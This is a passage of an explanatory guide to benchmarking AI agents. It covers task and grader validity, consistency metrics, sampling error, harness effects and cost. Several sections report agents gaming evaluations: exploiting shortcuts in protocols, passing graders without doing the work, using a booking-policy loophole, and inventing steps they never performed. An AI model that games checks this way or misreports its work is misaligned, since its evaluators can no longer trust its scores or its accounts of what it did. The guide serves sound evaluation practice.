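A benchmark can have the right mix of requests and still be too easy because its tasks are shorter. Wang and colleagues offer a way to check this. They take the trajectories of agents on existing benchmarks, group low-level actions such as clicks into meaningful steps, and define a task's complexity as the number of its smallest steps. An agent's autonomy is then the highest complexity at which it still succeeds often enough:

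autonomy = the largest k for which the success rate on tasks of complexity k is at least H

H is whatever success rate the user requires. Suppose the travel agent completes 95% of three-step jobs, 84% of five-step jobs and 62% of eight-step jobs. If H is 80%, its autonomy is 5. The agent would score 95% on a benchmark of three-step searches, but that score wouldn't help a company whose typical booking takes eight steps. The company could split the booking into shorter jobs, with the traveller approving the result of each, or keep a person involved until the agent improves.

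In the trajectories that Wang and colleagues studied, most domains had few or no tasks with more than six steps, so the benchmarks provide little evidence about long tasks outside a few fields such as computing and business. Even in software engineering, where agents did best, success fell sharply as tasks grew longer.

The measure is rough. To validate it, the researchers had a language model compare pairs of tasks from adjacent levels, and the model rated the supposedly harder task as harder in 82.6% of comparisons. Counting steps also ignores how much the steps depend on one another and whether the environment changes along the way. Paying for a fare that may expire takes few steps but can easily go wrong. The formula also picks the highest level the agent passes, even if the agent fails a lower one. This can happen, since agents struggled to find information on some simpler tasks. A developer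 should look at the success rate at every level before relying on the single number.

### When the work has legal requirements

Some users need evidence about more than completed tasks. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, drew on research into public administration to work out what a government body should expect from a benchmark. The paper speaks of six criteria but labels five:

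- **Process-based:** the tasks are meaningful pieces of work, and later ones depend on the results of earlier ones.
- **Realistic:** the tasks resemble real work, and together they reflect its real mix.
- **Specific to the public sector:** the work occurs there or has to meet the same requirements.
- **Cost:** the benchmark reports how much the agent costs to run.
- **Fairness:** the benchmark reports how well the agent serves different groups of people.

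The researchers searched preprints and conference proceedings and found about 1,300 papers. They used a language model to pick out those that introduced agent benchmarks and label them against the five criteria. No benchmark met all five, and only eight were both process-based and specific to the public sector. Cost figures appeared in 20.7% of the papers and fairness figures in 1.9%, while 77.6% reported neither and one paper reported both.

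To check the model's labels, the researchers annotated 54 papers by hand, with two people for each. The model's labels agreed well with theirs on cost and fairness but poorly on whether a benchmark was process-based. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that such errors do not threaten the main finding, because the model was generally more lenient than they were. It was more lenient on the process-based and realistic criteria, but it labelled only 15.2% of papers as relevant to the public sector, compared with 23.5% for the human annotators, so the review may have missed some suitable benchmarks. The finding that no benchmark meets every criterion probably still holds, because so few papers report both cost and fairness.

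Rystrøm and colleagues advise treating each criterion a benchmark doesn't meet as a limit on the conclusions its score can support. They don't conclude that public bodies should ignore existing benchmarks. WorkArena, for example, tests office skills that a government department also needs. A department that wants an agent to book official travel could use a general booking benchmark to rule out weak candidates, then measure the missing qualities itself. It could record the cost per completed trip and run the same requests in several languages, after deciding whether fairness means equal success rates or a minimum rate for every group.

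The same approach suits banks, hospitals and other regulated users, although their rules will lead to different criteria. They should also test the steps before and after the main decision. Studies of failed government systems, including the Dutch benefits scandal and Michigan's MIDAS, often fault the designers for concentrating on the decision and neglecting these steps. For official travel, they include checking that the traveller is entitled to the fare and keeping a record that an auditor can follow.

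## Checking that tasks and graders measure what they claim

A benchmark can closely resemble an agent's real work and still give misleading scores. Its tasks may be impossible, or its grader may accept wrong results, such as bookings that would leave a traveller stranded. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found such faults in most of the ten well-known benchmarks they examined. They turned their lessons into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which developers can use to inspect a benchmark before trusting it.

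### Task validity and outcome validity

The checklist rests on two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent did the task. Together they link the ability to the score:

agent has the ability ⇔ agent completes the task ⇔ grader reports success

Either link can fail in both directions. These invented faults would affect the travel agent's score:

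| | Score too high | Score too low |
|---|---|---|
| Task validity fails | The site lists only one flight, so an agent that cannot compare fares still picks the right one | The task asks for a hotel that is missing from the site's database |
| Outcome validity fails | The grader checks that a reservation exists but not its date | The grader accepts only one of two flights that fit the request |

The first part of the checklist has ten checks on task validity. They cover the tools (for example, whether outside services stay available), the environment (whether testers clear old data between tasks and keep the answers away from the agent) and the correctness of the tasks.

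The second part, on outcome validity, groups its checks by what the agent produces: a text answer, code, a changed environment or the result of a long chain of reasoning. For a booking agent, the checks on changed environments matter most. The grader should accept every final state a successful agent could reach. It should also look at records the agent had no reason to touch, because an agent might book the right flight but also cancel someone else's. The required change should be complicated enough that an agent can't produce it by luck.

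The third part covers reporting. Some faults are impractical to remove, so Zhu, Jin and colleagues want benchmark makers to disclose them and estimate their effect on scores. They also ask for measures of statistical significance and baselines, such as the score of a trivial agent.

### Faults in ten benchmarks

Zhu, Jin and colleagues applied the checklist to SWE-bench, SWE-Lancer, KernelBench, BIRD, Cybench, MLE-bench, GAIA, τ-bench, WebArena and OSWorld. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. Eight had weaknesses in their design or implementation that their developers did not acknowledge. The table shows the flaws whose effects the researchers measured.

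| Benchmark | Fault | Reported effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An agent that does nothing passes tasks it should refuse | 38 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer | The set-up does not fully separate agents from the tests | Up to 100% with no task solved |
| KernelBench | The tests miss edge cases and some arrangements of data in memory | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Text matching is lenient, and nobody validated the model that grades some answers | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
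| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed, so the grader looks for page elements that no longer exist | 28 points too low |

An agent can pass some τ-bench tasks without doing anything. Some of the benchmark's simulated customers ask for things the airline forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. But an agent that returns an empty response also leaves the database unchanged, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent using GPT-4o.

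Zhu, Jin and colleagues describe this as a failure of task validity in one place and list it under outcome checks in another. Either way, the fix is to require the agent to tell the customer why it cannot make the change, and to have the grader check that it did.

These figures can overstate the error in a real agent's score. An agent can score 38% by doing nothing, but one that read the airline's rules and correctly refused the change deserved to pass, so not every agent's score is inflated by 38 points. The OSWorld figure also seems to be an upper limit. Thirteen of the 46 Chrome tasks (28%) had broken, so an agent would lose 28 points only if it could otherwise have solved all thirteen.

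The checklist was more directly useful on CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark that the researchers revised with it. One check had counted attempted attacks as successful, which raised scores by 32.5 points. Agents also passed another check suspiciously often in trial runs, which led the researchers to a bug. Fixing it lowered success rates by 10%.

Even a sound set of tests may support a narrower claim than its users want to make. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet that attempted real software issues and passed the maintainers' own tests on 38% of them (±19 points). METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, reviewed some of the submissions by hand and found that none was ready to merge as it stood. The tests were reasonable evidence that the core code often worked, but poor evidence that a maintainer would accept it.

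### When the grader rejects good work

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on it and later 95%. Anthropic presents the increase mainly as an example of grading bugs, but notes that the second score also came from a less restrictive harness. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post by the benchmark's developers, separates the two effects. Changing the harness raised the score from 42% to 78%, and correcting the grading raised it to 95%, so grading accounts for 17 of the 53 points gained.

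The developers had tried to make the grader tolerant by running each paper's code three times and accepting any answer within a 95% prediction interval based on those runs. But when all three runs gave the same number, the interval shrank to that number, and the grader rejected answers that differed by a tiny fraction. Other tasks were ambiguous, and the grader failed agents that had chosen a reasonable interpretation. The developers checked eight affected tasks by hand and marked them all correct. They removed a ninth because its dataset was no longer online.

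Many of these errors were hard to see when the benchmark was new and the best agents scored about 20%, because a grader can reject an unexpected but correct method only after an agent is good enough to find one.

Anthropic also describes a fault in several of METR's tasks. They asked the agent to optimise something until it reached a stated score, but the grader required a higher one. Models such as Claude lost marks for stopping at the stated score as instructed, while models that ignored it and kept optimising could pass.

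METR has since removed 15 of its 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 more, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). It usually did so because a task's description was confusing, its scoring had errors, or agents could easily pass it without doing the intended work.

The τ²-bench booking task that Claude Opus 4.5 failed by using a policy loophole to help the customer is harder to judge. If the policy permitted the booking, the grader's list of acceptable final states was incomplete. But if the airline would prefer an agent that doesn't exploit loopholes, as it might, the failure was fair. Anthropic's standard for a good task is that two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and here they might not. The task's author has to decide whether the agent should follow the policy as written or as the airline meant it, and state this in the instructions.

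### Protocol validity

Agents can pass some graders without doing the task, and the cause may lie outside both the task description and the grader. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines the whole protocol, including what the agent can see and change and what feedback it gets. A protocol is valid if an agent needs the intended ability to earn the score.

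To show that a protocol failed, they look for three things in the record of a run: the protocol offered a shortcut, the run made use of it, and the grader gave credit for the result. (If the grader simply accepts invalid work, the agent need not have used anything.) Where they also have a fair score for the same task, they calculate the inflation:

inflation = score obtained through the shortcut − score without the shortcut

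Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 trajectories from 15 benchmarks, using a language model to assess the evidence. They found misleading scores in 67% of the trajectories from Frontier Science, a benchmark of scientific problems, and in 24 of 36 from AutoLab. No other benchmark exceeded 22%, and some had no misleading scores. In five cases with a score for comparison, scores were inflated by 0.45 to 1.00, where 1 is full marks. The largest inflation came from a grader that gave full marks to an empty submission.

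These results show that the damage can be severe, but they don't reliably show how common it is. The Frontier Science sample contained only runs that had passed. Including failed runs lowers the share from 67% to 34%. For five other benchmarks, the researchers audited trajectories that already looked suspicious. The audit also made errors. Of 53 trajectories that people had labelled, 38 were real cases, and the audit found 29 of them and wrongly flagged two other trajectories.

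Better protocols seem to reduce gaming. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, first gave agents 12 research tasks in their published form and found serious gaming of the evaluation in five. For the final benchmark of 25 tasks, they kept the test data away from the working agent, had a separate agent do the scoring, and had another audit the trajectories. The auditors flagged no runs. The researchers changed several things at once, including the selection of tasks, so it's unclear which safeguard mattered most.

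### Reliable graders can still be wrong

Errors in tasks, simulated users and graders can also compound. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, proposes this limit on the validity of a score:

V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

V₁ is how well the tasks represent the intended ability, V₂ is how closely results with simulated users match results with real ones, and V₃ is how well the grader agrees with an independent reference. Each lies between 0 and 1. If they are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75, the validity of the score is at most their product, 0.42, even though none of the three values is very low. Caban presents the formula as a heuristic, and it assumes the three kinds of error are independent.

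The formula is a useful reminder, but Caban's estimates for it are weak. A do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, and Caban mistakenly uses that figure to set V₁ at 0.62 for the retail tasks. Zhu, Jin and colleagues put the share of retail tasks with this flaw at 6%, which would make V₁ 0.94.

Caban gives no value of V₃ for any of the benchmarks, and so no total. τ-bench, OSWorld and SWE-bench each use fixed rules to grade, which always give the same output the same grade, even when that grade is wrong. In Caban's example, a grader that looks for the word "Paris" accepts an answer stating that Paris is not the capital of France. Repeating the grading would never expose the mistake, so someone has to compare the rule's grades with a person's.

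When a model or a person does the grading, raw agreement can be misleading too. Suppose a model grader and a human each pass 90% of trials. Even if they chose at random, they would agree 82% of the time, because both would pass 81% of trials and both would fail 1%. A common correction is:

corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two agree on 85% of trials, the corrected figure is only 0.17. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no statistic with this correction. Caban deliberately looked for different kinds of failure, so the survey can't show how common the omission is across the field.

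Graders can differ widely in how well they agree with human raters. In an experiment Caban cites, simple text matching had a corrected agreement of 0.05 with human raters, a single model grader reached 0.57, and three models voting together reached 0.43. Two humans reached 0.84 with each other. A developer who plans to use a model grader should mark a sample of trials by hand and calculate the grader's corrected agreement with those marks, instead of assuming that more graders will raise it.

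### Grading the result or the path

Evaluators disagree about how much of a trial the grader should examine. Anthropic advises developers to grade what the agent produced, not the path it took. Agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designer did not expect, so a test that requires particular tool calls in a particular order fails good work, such as a correct travel booking where the agent searched for the hotel before the flight.

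Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, argue that the result is not enough. An agent can reach the right final state after doing something harmful, or invent steps that it never carried out. Their benchmark of 300 tasks therefore combines the trajectory, logs kept by the services the agent uses, and a snapshot of the final environment. It scores each trial as follows:

score = safety × (α × completion + β × robustness)

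The weights α and β add up to 1. Robustness is the share of tool types that the agent got working again after the testers injected errors. Suppose the travel agent completes its booking and recovers one of two failing tools. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, it scores 0.9. If it also broke a rule by paying without approval, safety is 0 and so is the score. (Completion under policy, a related measure, counts only the tasks an agent finishes without breaking a rule.)

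Ye and colleagues compared their combined system with a single language model acting as the judge. The judge missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the system found, and 15 of the 118 robustness problems. They present this as evidence against grading that ignores the trajectory, but the judge was given the full conversation, including every tool call, and lacked only the service logs and the final snapshot. When the researchers added the logs, it still missed the same 12 violations and raised two false alarms.

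The experiment is therefore good evidence for using code to enforce clear rules, but it provides little evidence of how many violations a grader would miss by checking only the result. There is reason to check the agent's steps whatever that number is, because an agent can make a perfect reservation and still leak a passport number along the way.

The two positions are closer than they sound, because Anthropic objects to prescribing every step an agent takes, which still allows a test to require a few. Its example test for a refund agent checks that the ticket is resolved, but also requires the agent to call a tool that verifies the customer's identity.

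A developer can decide whether to grade a step by asking whether anyone would object to it even if the agent booked the right flight. Nobody minds which airline the agent searched first, so the grader can check only the result. The traveller would mind a payment she hadn't approved, so the grader needs to check that approval came before payment. Code should check any precise rule, and a model or a person should judge matters such as tone.

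Developers who also want to know whether an agent works sensibly can score this separately. *ClawTrack* (2026) has an outcome grader, which covers completion, safety and recovery from tool errors, and a process grader, which rates every turn of the trajectory. An agent that books the right trip clumsily therefore loses points only in the process score.

### A short inspection before adopting a benchmark

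The developer should start by running a reference solution, a known correct answer, through the grader for each task. If the grader rejects it, either the task or the grader is broken. Zhong and colleagues applied a similar rule to their research tasks, including each one only after they had reproduced the published result. Booking tasks are worth testing with a second correct solution too, such as another flight that meets the request, because a grader that accepts the first solution may still reject other valid ones.

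Next, the developer should run an agent that does nothing. If it passes any tasks, the developer should find out why. When refusing is the right response, the grader should require the agent to communicate its refusal. If the developer can't change the grader, they should report the do-nothing agent's score beside every other result.

Next, the developer reads failed trajectories and decides whether, in each one, the agent made a mistake or the grader rejected good work. Twenty failures chosen at random are a reasonable start, but even if none of them are unfair, about one in seven of all failures could still be. The developer should read some successes too, since failures alone can't reveal a grader that is too lenient. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes an ongoing process in which software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people review them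 before METR settles the scores.

Finally, a task that no agent ever passes may be broken. Anthropic says that when a leading model fails a task in every one of many trials, the task is usually broken. The developer should use the strongest agent available for this check, because a weak one will also fail tasks that are merely hard. An unsolved task should stay if the reference solution passes and a person can complete the task from the same instructions. Deleting every unsolved task would remove the hardest valid ones and raise the score without any improvement in the agent.

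## Choosing a score: consistency, cost and the software around the model

With sound tasks and graders, each trial of the travel agent ends in a pass or a fail, and the developer must summarize hundreds of these results in a few numbers. The same results can produce a score of 98% or 42%, depending on what the developer counts.

### Three ways to count successes

The simplest score, pass@1, is the probability that the agent completes a task in a single trial. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If the agent succeeds at a task with probability p, and the trials are independent, then:

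pass@1 = p

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If an agent has a 75% chance of success on each trial, pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, or 98%, and pass^3 is 0.75³, or 42%. With ten trials, pass@10 is almost 100% and pass^10 is 6%.

Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents whose customers expect them to work every time. Pass@k also requires that someone can recognise the successful attempt and that the failed ones do no harm. A coding agent often meets both conditions, because the developer can run the tests and discard the patches that fail. So does a travel-planning agent that drafts three itineraries for the traveller to choose from. An agent that pays for the bookings does not meet both conditions, because a failed attempt may leave the traveller with a hotel but no flight.

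The right score also depends on whether a person checks the agent's work. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works unsupervised.

In practice nobody knows p, so the developer has to estimate it from repeated trials. If the agent passes c of m trials at a task, the standard estimates, which Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, average over all tasks, are:

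pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose the agent makes a booking correctly in four out of five trials. Of the ten ways to choose three trials, four contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 40%. Cubing the observed 80% would give 51%, but this method overestimates pass^3 on average.

### What an average hides

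Two agents with the same pass@1 can differ a lot in consistency. Suppose one agent succeeds 75% of the time on each of two tasks. Its mean pass^3, the chance of succeeding in all three attempts at a task, is 42%. Another agent always succeeds on the first task and succeeds half the time on the second. Its pass@1 is also 75%, but its mean pass^3 is (100% + 12.5%) / 2, or 56%. All of the second agent's failures are on one task, so its developer knows where to look for the fault.

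Real agents are much more like the second one. Bjarnason and colleagues ran several coding agents ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The table compares two of these agents' results with those their averages would imply if every task were equally hard.

| | DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | Devstral-2 in nano-agent |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 34.4% | 63.5% |
| pass@5, measured | 52.9% | 76.2% |
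| pass@5, if all tasks were equally hard | 88% | 99% |
| pass^5, measured | 15.5% | 49.1% |
| pass^5, if all tasks were equally hard | 0.5% | 10% |

Calculating pass^5 from the published average would therefore give a badly wrong figure, so a developer can get an accurate one only by running the trials and computing it task by task.

Pass^k applies when the same request is repeated, such as booking a commuter's weekly flight. If a customer instead makes three unrelated requests, each equally likely to be of the easy or the hard type, either agent completes all three with probability 0.75³, which is again 42%, so the plain average is the right starting point for her.

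Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency separately from success. For each task they take the success rate p, calculate (2p − 1)² and average the results. A task the agent always passes or always fails scores 1, and a task it passes half the time scores 0. An agent that fails everything is therefore perfectly consistent, so the score should be reported with the success rate. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with five runs per task, on GAIA and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Consistency remained low throughout, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. Their overall reliability score, which also covers robustness and calibrated confidence, improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. They used one harness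 per benchmark, so another harness might give different results.

### Sampling error

Suppose the travel agent passes 80 of 100 tasks, with one trial each. Another 100 tasks of the same kind would probably give a somewhat different score. If the tasks are a random sample of the work, the uncertainty is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 4 points

95% interval = 80% ± 1.96 × 4 points = 72% to 88%

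A rival agent's score of 83% is well inside that range. If the two agents had been tested on separate sets of 100 tasks, the lead would have to be about 11 points to be unlikely to arise by chance.

Comparing two agents task by task on the same tasks makes smaller differences detectable, because a hard task lowers both scores. *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark of programming in a game engine, ran each of 13 models 16 times on each of 84 tasks, for 1,344 trials per model. For a typical pair of models, the smallest difference it can reliably detect is 9.2 points with task-by-task comparison and 18.3 points without it, so a 3-point lead would be inconclusive either way.

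More trials don't solve this because the score varies for two reasons, which *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) separates. Some tasks are harder than others, and the agent behaves differently from one trial to the next. With n tasks and T trials of each:

variance of the score = (variance between tasks + variance within tasks / T) / n

Extra trials of each task shrink only the variance within tasks. Suppose an agent always succeeds at half the tasks and succeeds 60% of the time at the others, for an average of 80%. The variance between tasks is 0.04 and the average variance within tasks is 0.12.

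| Tasks | Trials of each | Total trials | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | ± 7.8 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | ± 4.5 points |
| 100 | Unlimited | Unlimited | ± 3.9 points |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | ± 3.9 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | ± 2.5 points |

A developer who wants to know how the agent will do on new requests should therefore spend most of the budget on more tasks. Measuring pass^k still requires repeated trials, which also help when the developer cares about a fixed set of tasks, for example when checking that an update has broken nothing. Repeated trials cannot correct a systematic fault, such as a grader that rejects good bookings.

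On a fixed set of tasks, run-to-run noise is larger than many published improvements. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the best and worst of ten runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which should make the model always pick its most likely next token, did not remove the noise. Runs typically diverged within the first 1% of the trajectory. In one pair, the model's reasoning matched for 93 tokens, then one run searched a single file and failed to fix the bug, while the other searched a whole directory and fixed it.

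On a benchmark of 500 tasks, with the median amount of noise in the data, a developer would need about nine runs of each agent to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. Those runs wouldn't show whether the improvement would carry over to other tasks.

A small team can start without hundreds of tasks. Anthropic suggests 20 to 50, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. With 30 tasks and a 50% success rate, the confidence interval is about 18 points either way, so the team can detect a jump from 30% to 70% but cannot tell a gain of two tasks from chance.

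### The harness and the hardware

A formula can estimate sampling error, but not the effect of differences in set-up. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, tried to reproduce the scores developers had reported on 731 coding tasks. It ran OpenAI's models in OpenAI's own harness, Codex CLI, and ran every model in Terminus-2, which offers only a command line.

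| Model | Reported by its developer | CAIS, Codex CLI | CAIS, Terminus-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 54.7% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 50.7% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.4% | 52.1% | 37.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | Not run | 56.7% |

GPT-5.4 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by about 4 points in the developers' figures but trails it by about 6 in the shared harness. GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest of the three OpenAI models, did about as well in Codex CLI as the full-size model in Terminus-2. GPT-5.4's 3-point shortfall in Codex CLI is harder to interpret, since it could come from chance, hardware or the fixes CAIS made to stop agents finding the answers in a repository's history.

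Companies' launch announcements often put scores from different set-ups in one table. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) compared several announcements from the same week. Claude Opus 5 scored 26.9% on AutomationBench in Anthropic's table and 50.3% in Meta's. Marie suspects that the benchmark's version, harness, tools, budget or scoring differed, but readers cannot tell which from the tables.

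Zhang and colleagues argue that the harness often matters more than the choice among leading models. When they tested three models in three harnesses on 100 coding tasks, the variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models, and six of nine comparisons changed order. But *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that, across many benchmarks, the gap between its best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between its best and worst harnesses.

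Most of the disagreement probably comes from which models were tested. The three that Zhang and colleagues tested scored within 5 points of one another in every harness, so the choice of model could account for little of the variance. With gaps that small and only 100 tasks, chance could also have caused some of the changes in the models' order. The harness is therefore an important concern for a developer choosing between two leading models. The model will usually decide the result when a leading model is compared with a much weaker one, although GPT-5.4 nano's results are a reason not to rely on that.

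Hardware has a smaller effect, but it can still reorder a leaderboard. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* ran the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in the same harness under six limits on computing resources. The model's success rate was 6 points higher with no limit than with the benchmark's recommended resources as a strict ceiling. Up to about three times the recommended amount, extra resources mostly prevented crashes, and differences in score were within the noise. Beyond that, the extra resources let the agent use methods that had been impossible, such as installing large software packages that would have exhausted the memory.

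On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, five times the baseline memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads under 3 points unless the set-ups match. It has noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it has not measured this. For an agent that books travel, slow responses are likely to matter more than memory, because a fare can expire while the agent waits.

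### Time and token budgets

An agent with more time can try more things, so a score is hard to interpret without the time limit. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed team, gives agents at least 12 hours for each of its 134 tasks, which cover areas such as science, software and professional work. The agent can submit work repeatedly and receives feedback. The benchmark records the agent's best score so far on a scale of 0 to 100, so the effect of extra time is easier to see than in most benchmarks.

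| Model | 2 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 48.1 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 44.5 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 36.5 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 32.9 | 37.4 |

Claude Opus 4.8 leads at every time limit, but GPT-5.5 with six hours beats Claude Opus 4.8 with two. The ByteDance team fits the average scores with this curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time at which the agent reaches half of it, and β controls how steeply the score rises. The same form of curve also fitted runs of 28 hours on 80 tasks and 72 hours on 18 tasks, in which scores kept rising but more and more slowly. The curve describes averages over many tasks. On a single task, an agent may make no progress for hours and then improve suddenly.

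The curve tracks the best submission so far and can never fall, so longer runs would look better even if the agent were only making more guesses. To check this, the team gave Claude Opus 4.8 12 hours on each of 17 tasks, either as one continuous run or as six separate two-hour attempts with the best result kept. The continuous run scored 43.0 and the separate attempts 36.1, so the agent was using what it had learned. Pass@k counts only separate attempts, so it would not measure that benefit.

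The size of the context window, the amount of text the model can process at once, is also part of the budget. On 42 of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.4 points higher at 12 hours with a window of a million tokens than with 200,000. In the main results, Opus mostly ran with the larger window, while GPT-5.5 had 256,000 tokens. Opus's lead of 2.9 points over GPT-5.5 may therefore be partly due to its larger window.

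Time limits matter for shorter work too. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tests whether agents can write data for improving AI models. When it raised the time limit from 45 minutes to 180, the score of the model Kimi K3 rose from 0.184 to 0.541. The model's best area also changed, from tasks based on AutomationBench to scientific terminal tasks.

*Into the Unknown* (2026) tested nine agents on open research problems and found no evidence that longer runs produced better submissions. The fastest agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, took a median of 2.9 hours and did best, while DeepSeek V4 Pro took 19.5 hours and was among the worst. This doesn't contradict *EdgeBench*, which follows the same agent as its time increases, because *Into the Unknown* mainly compares different agents, and a weak agent may take longer because it is stuck.

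Using more tokens for reasoning doesn't guarantee higher accuracy either. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and higher effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of them. The travel agent's developer should set the limits that customers will experience, perhaps two minutes per reply, and test within them.

### What a success costs

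The same leaderboard records what each agent costs to run. On a web-browsing benchmark, one agent using Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 and another using GPT-5 cost $171, though their accuracy differed by only two points. The leaderboard's team plots accuracy against cost to find the Pareto frontier, the set of agents for which no other agent is both cheaper and more accurate. The most expensive run was on that frontier in only one of nine benchmarks.

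A cheap agent can be a bad choice if its failures are expensive. Suppose one travel agent costs $0.40 per booking and succeeds 80% of the time, while another costs $1.40 and succeeds 84% of the time. Per 100 bookings, the second costs $100 more and fails four fewer times, so it is worth the money if each failure costs the company more than $25 in staff time and refunds.

Developers should record token use as well as dollar cost, because prices change. The price of OpenAI's o3, for example, fell by 80% after its release. Token counts also help reveal waste in the harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites an experiment by Ben Sghaier and colleagues that tested 35 successive releases of one harness with the same model. Token use nearly doubled across the releases, with no significant gain in score.

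### Making tests cheaper

Running a benchmark enough times to detect small gains is expensive. In June 2026, one run of SWE-bench Verified with leading models cost between $715 and $935, according to public leaderboard figures cited in *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The nine runs needed to detect a 2-point gain would cost more than $6,000 per agent.

Evaluators can save money by dropping tasks that do little to distinguish better agents from worse ones. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, keeps only tasks with a pass rate between 30% and 70% in earlier attempts, because the information a task provides about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. This value is highest at 50% and zero when every attempt passes or every attempt fails.

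On seven benchmarks, this rule removed between 44% and 70% of the tasks and largely preserved the ranking. For the airline tasks in τ-bench, it kept 28 of 50 and cut about $10 from the typical $22 cost of a run. The rank correlation with the full benchmark was about 0.95, where 1 means an identical order. Random subsets of the same size did worse on average, and an unlucky draw could have a correlation as low as 0.71.

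The method preserves rankings much better than scores. Ndzomga found that when the earlier results didn't include the new agent's harness, even the best selection method for each benchmark put about one pair of agents in ten in the wrong order, and predictions of the full score became far less accurate. The full rankings were also noisy, since most came from one trial per task. The rule needs full results from at least five to ten agents before it can be used, and it failed on SciCode, where only four of 65 tasks were of medium difficulty. A large jump in ability can make the selected tasks too easy. The subset also leaves out the easy bookings that a release test needs.

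*EarlyEval* keeps all the tasks but shortens the trials. Shi and colleagues trained two small classifiers on other agents' past trajectories, one to predict success and the other to predict failure. After each step, each classifier estimates the probability of its outcome from signs such as repeated actions, error messages and test results. If either probability reaches a set threshold, the system stops the trial and records the predicted result.

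| Benchmark | Threshold | Steps saved | Input tokens saved | Average error in an agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.75 | 63% | 82% | 4.1 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.95 | 26% | 33% | 1.1 points |
| Terminal-Bench, unfamiliar harness | 0.85 | 18% | 29% | 2.0 points |
| Toolathlon, a tool-use benchmark | 0.90 | 23% | 44% | 0.9 points |

Rankings again changed little, with correlations of 0.96 or higher at the recommended settings. But some errors were larger than the average. On Terminal-Bench, one agent using Claude Opus 4.5 lost 4.6 points. The success classifier was unreliable there, so Shi and colleagues used only the failure classifier for that ranking, which meant that every classification mistake lowered a score.

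Early stopping suits a developer comparing many versions of an agent on a public benchmark with plenty of past trajectories. It is riskier for booking tasks, where the agent can do everything right until the payment fails. Combining it with Ndzomga's rule may also save less than expected from their separate figures, since the outcomes of medium-difficulty tasks are probably the hardest to predict. A sensible compromise is to use these methods to discard weak versions, then run the remaining ones to the end on the full set of tasks.

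## Testing agents in environments that change

Time limits matter more when the environment changes while the agent works. For example, a fare can rise while a travel-booking agent compares hotels. The booking company can also redesign its checkout page between test dates, so scores from March and September may come from different tests.

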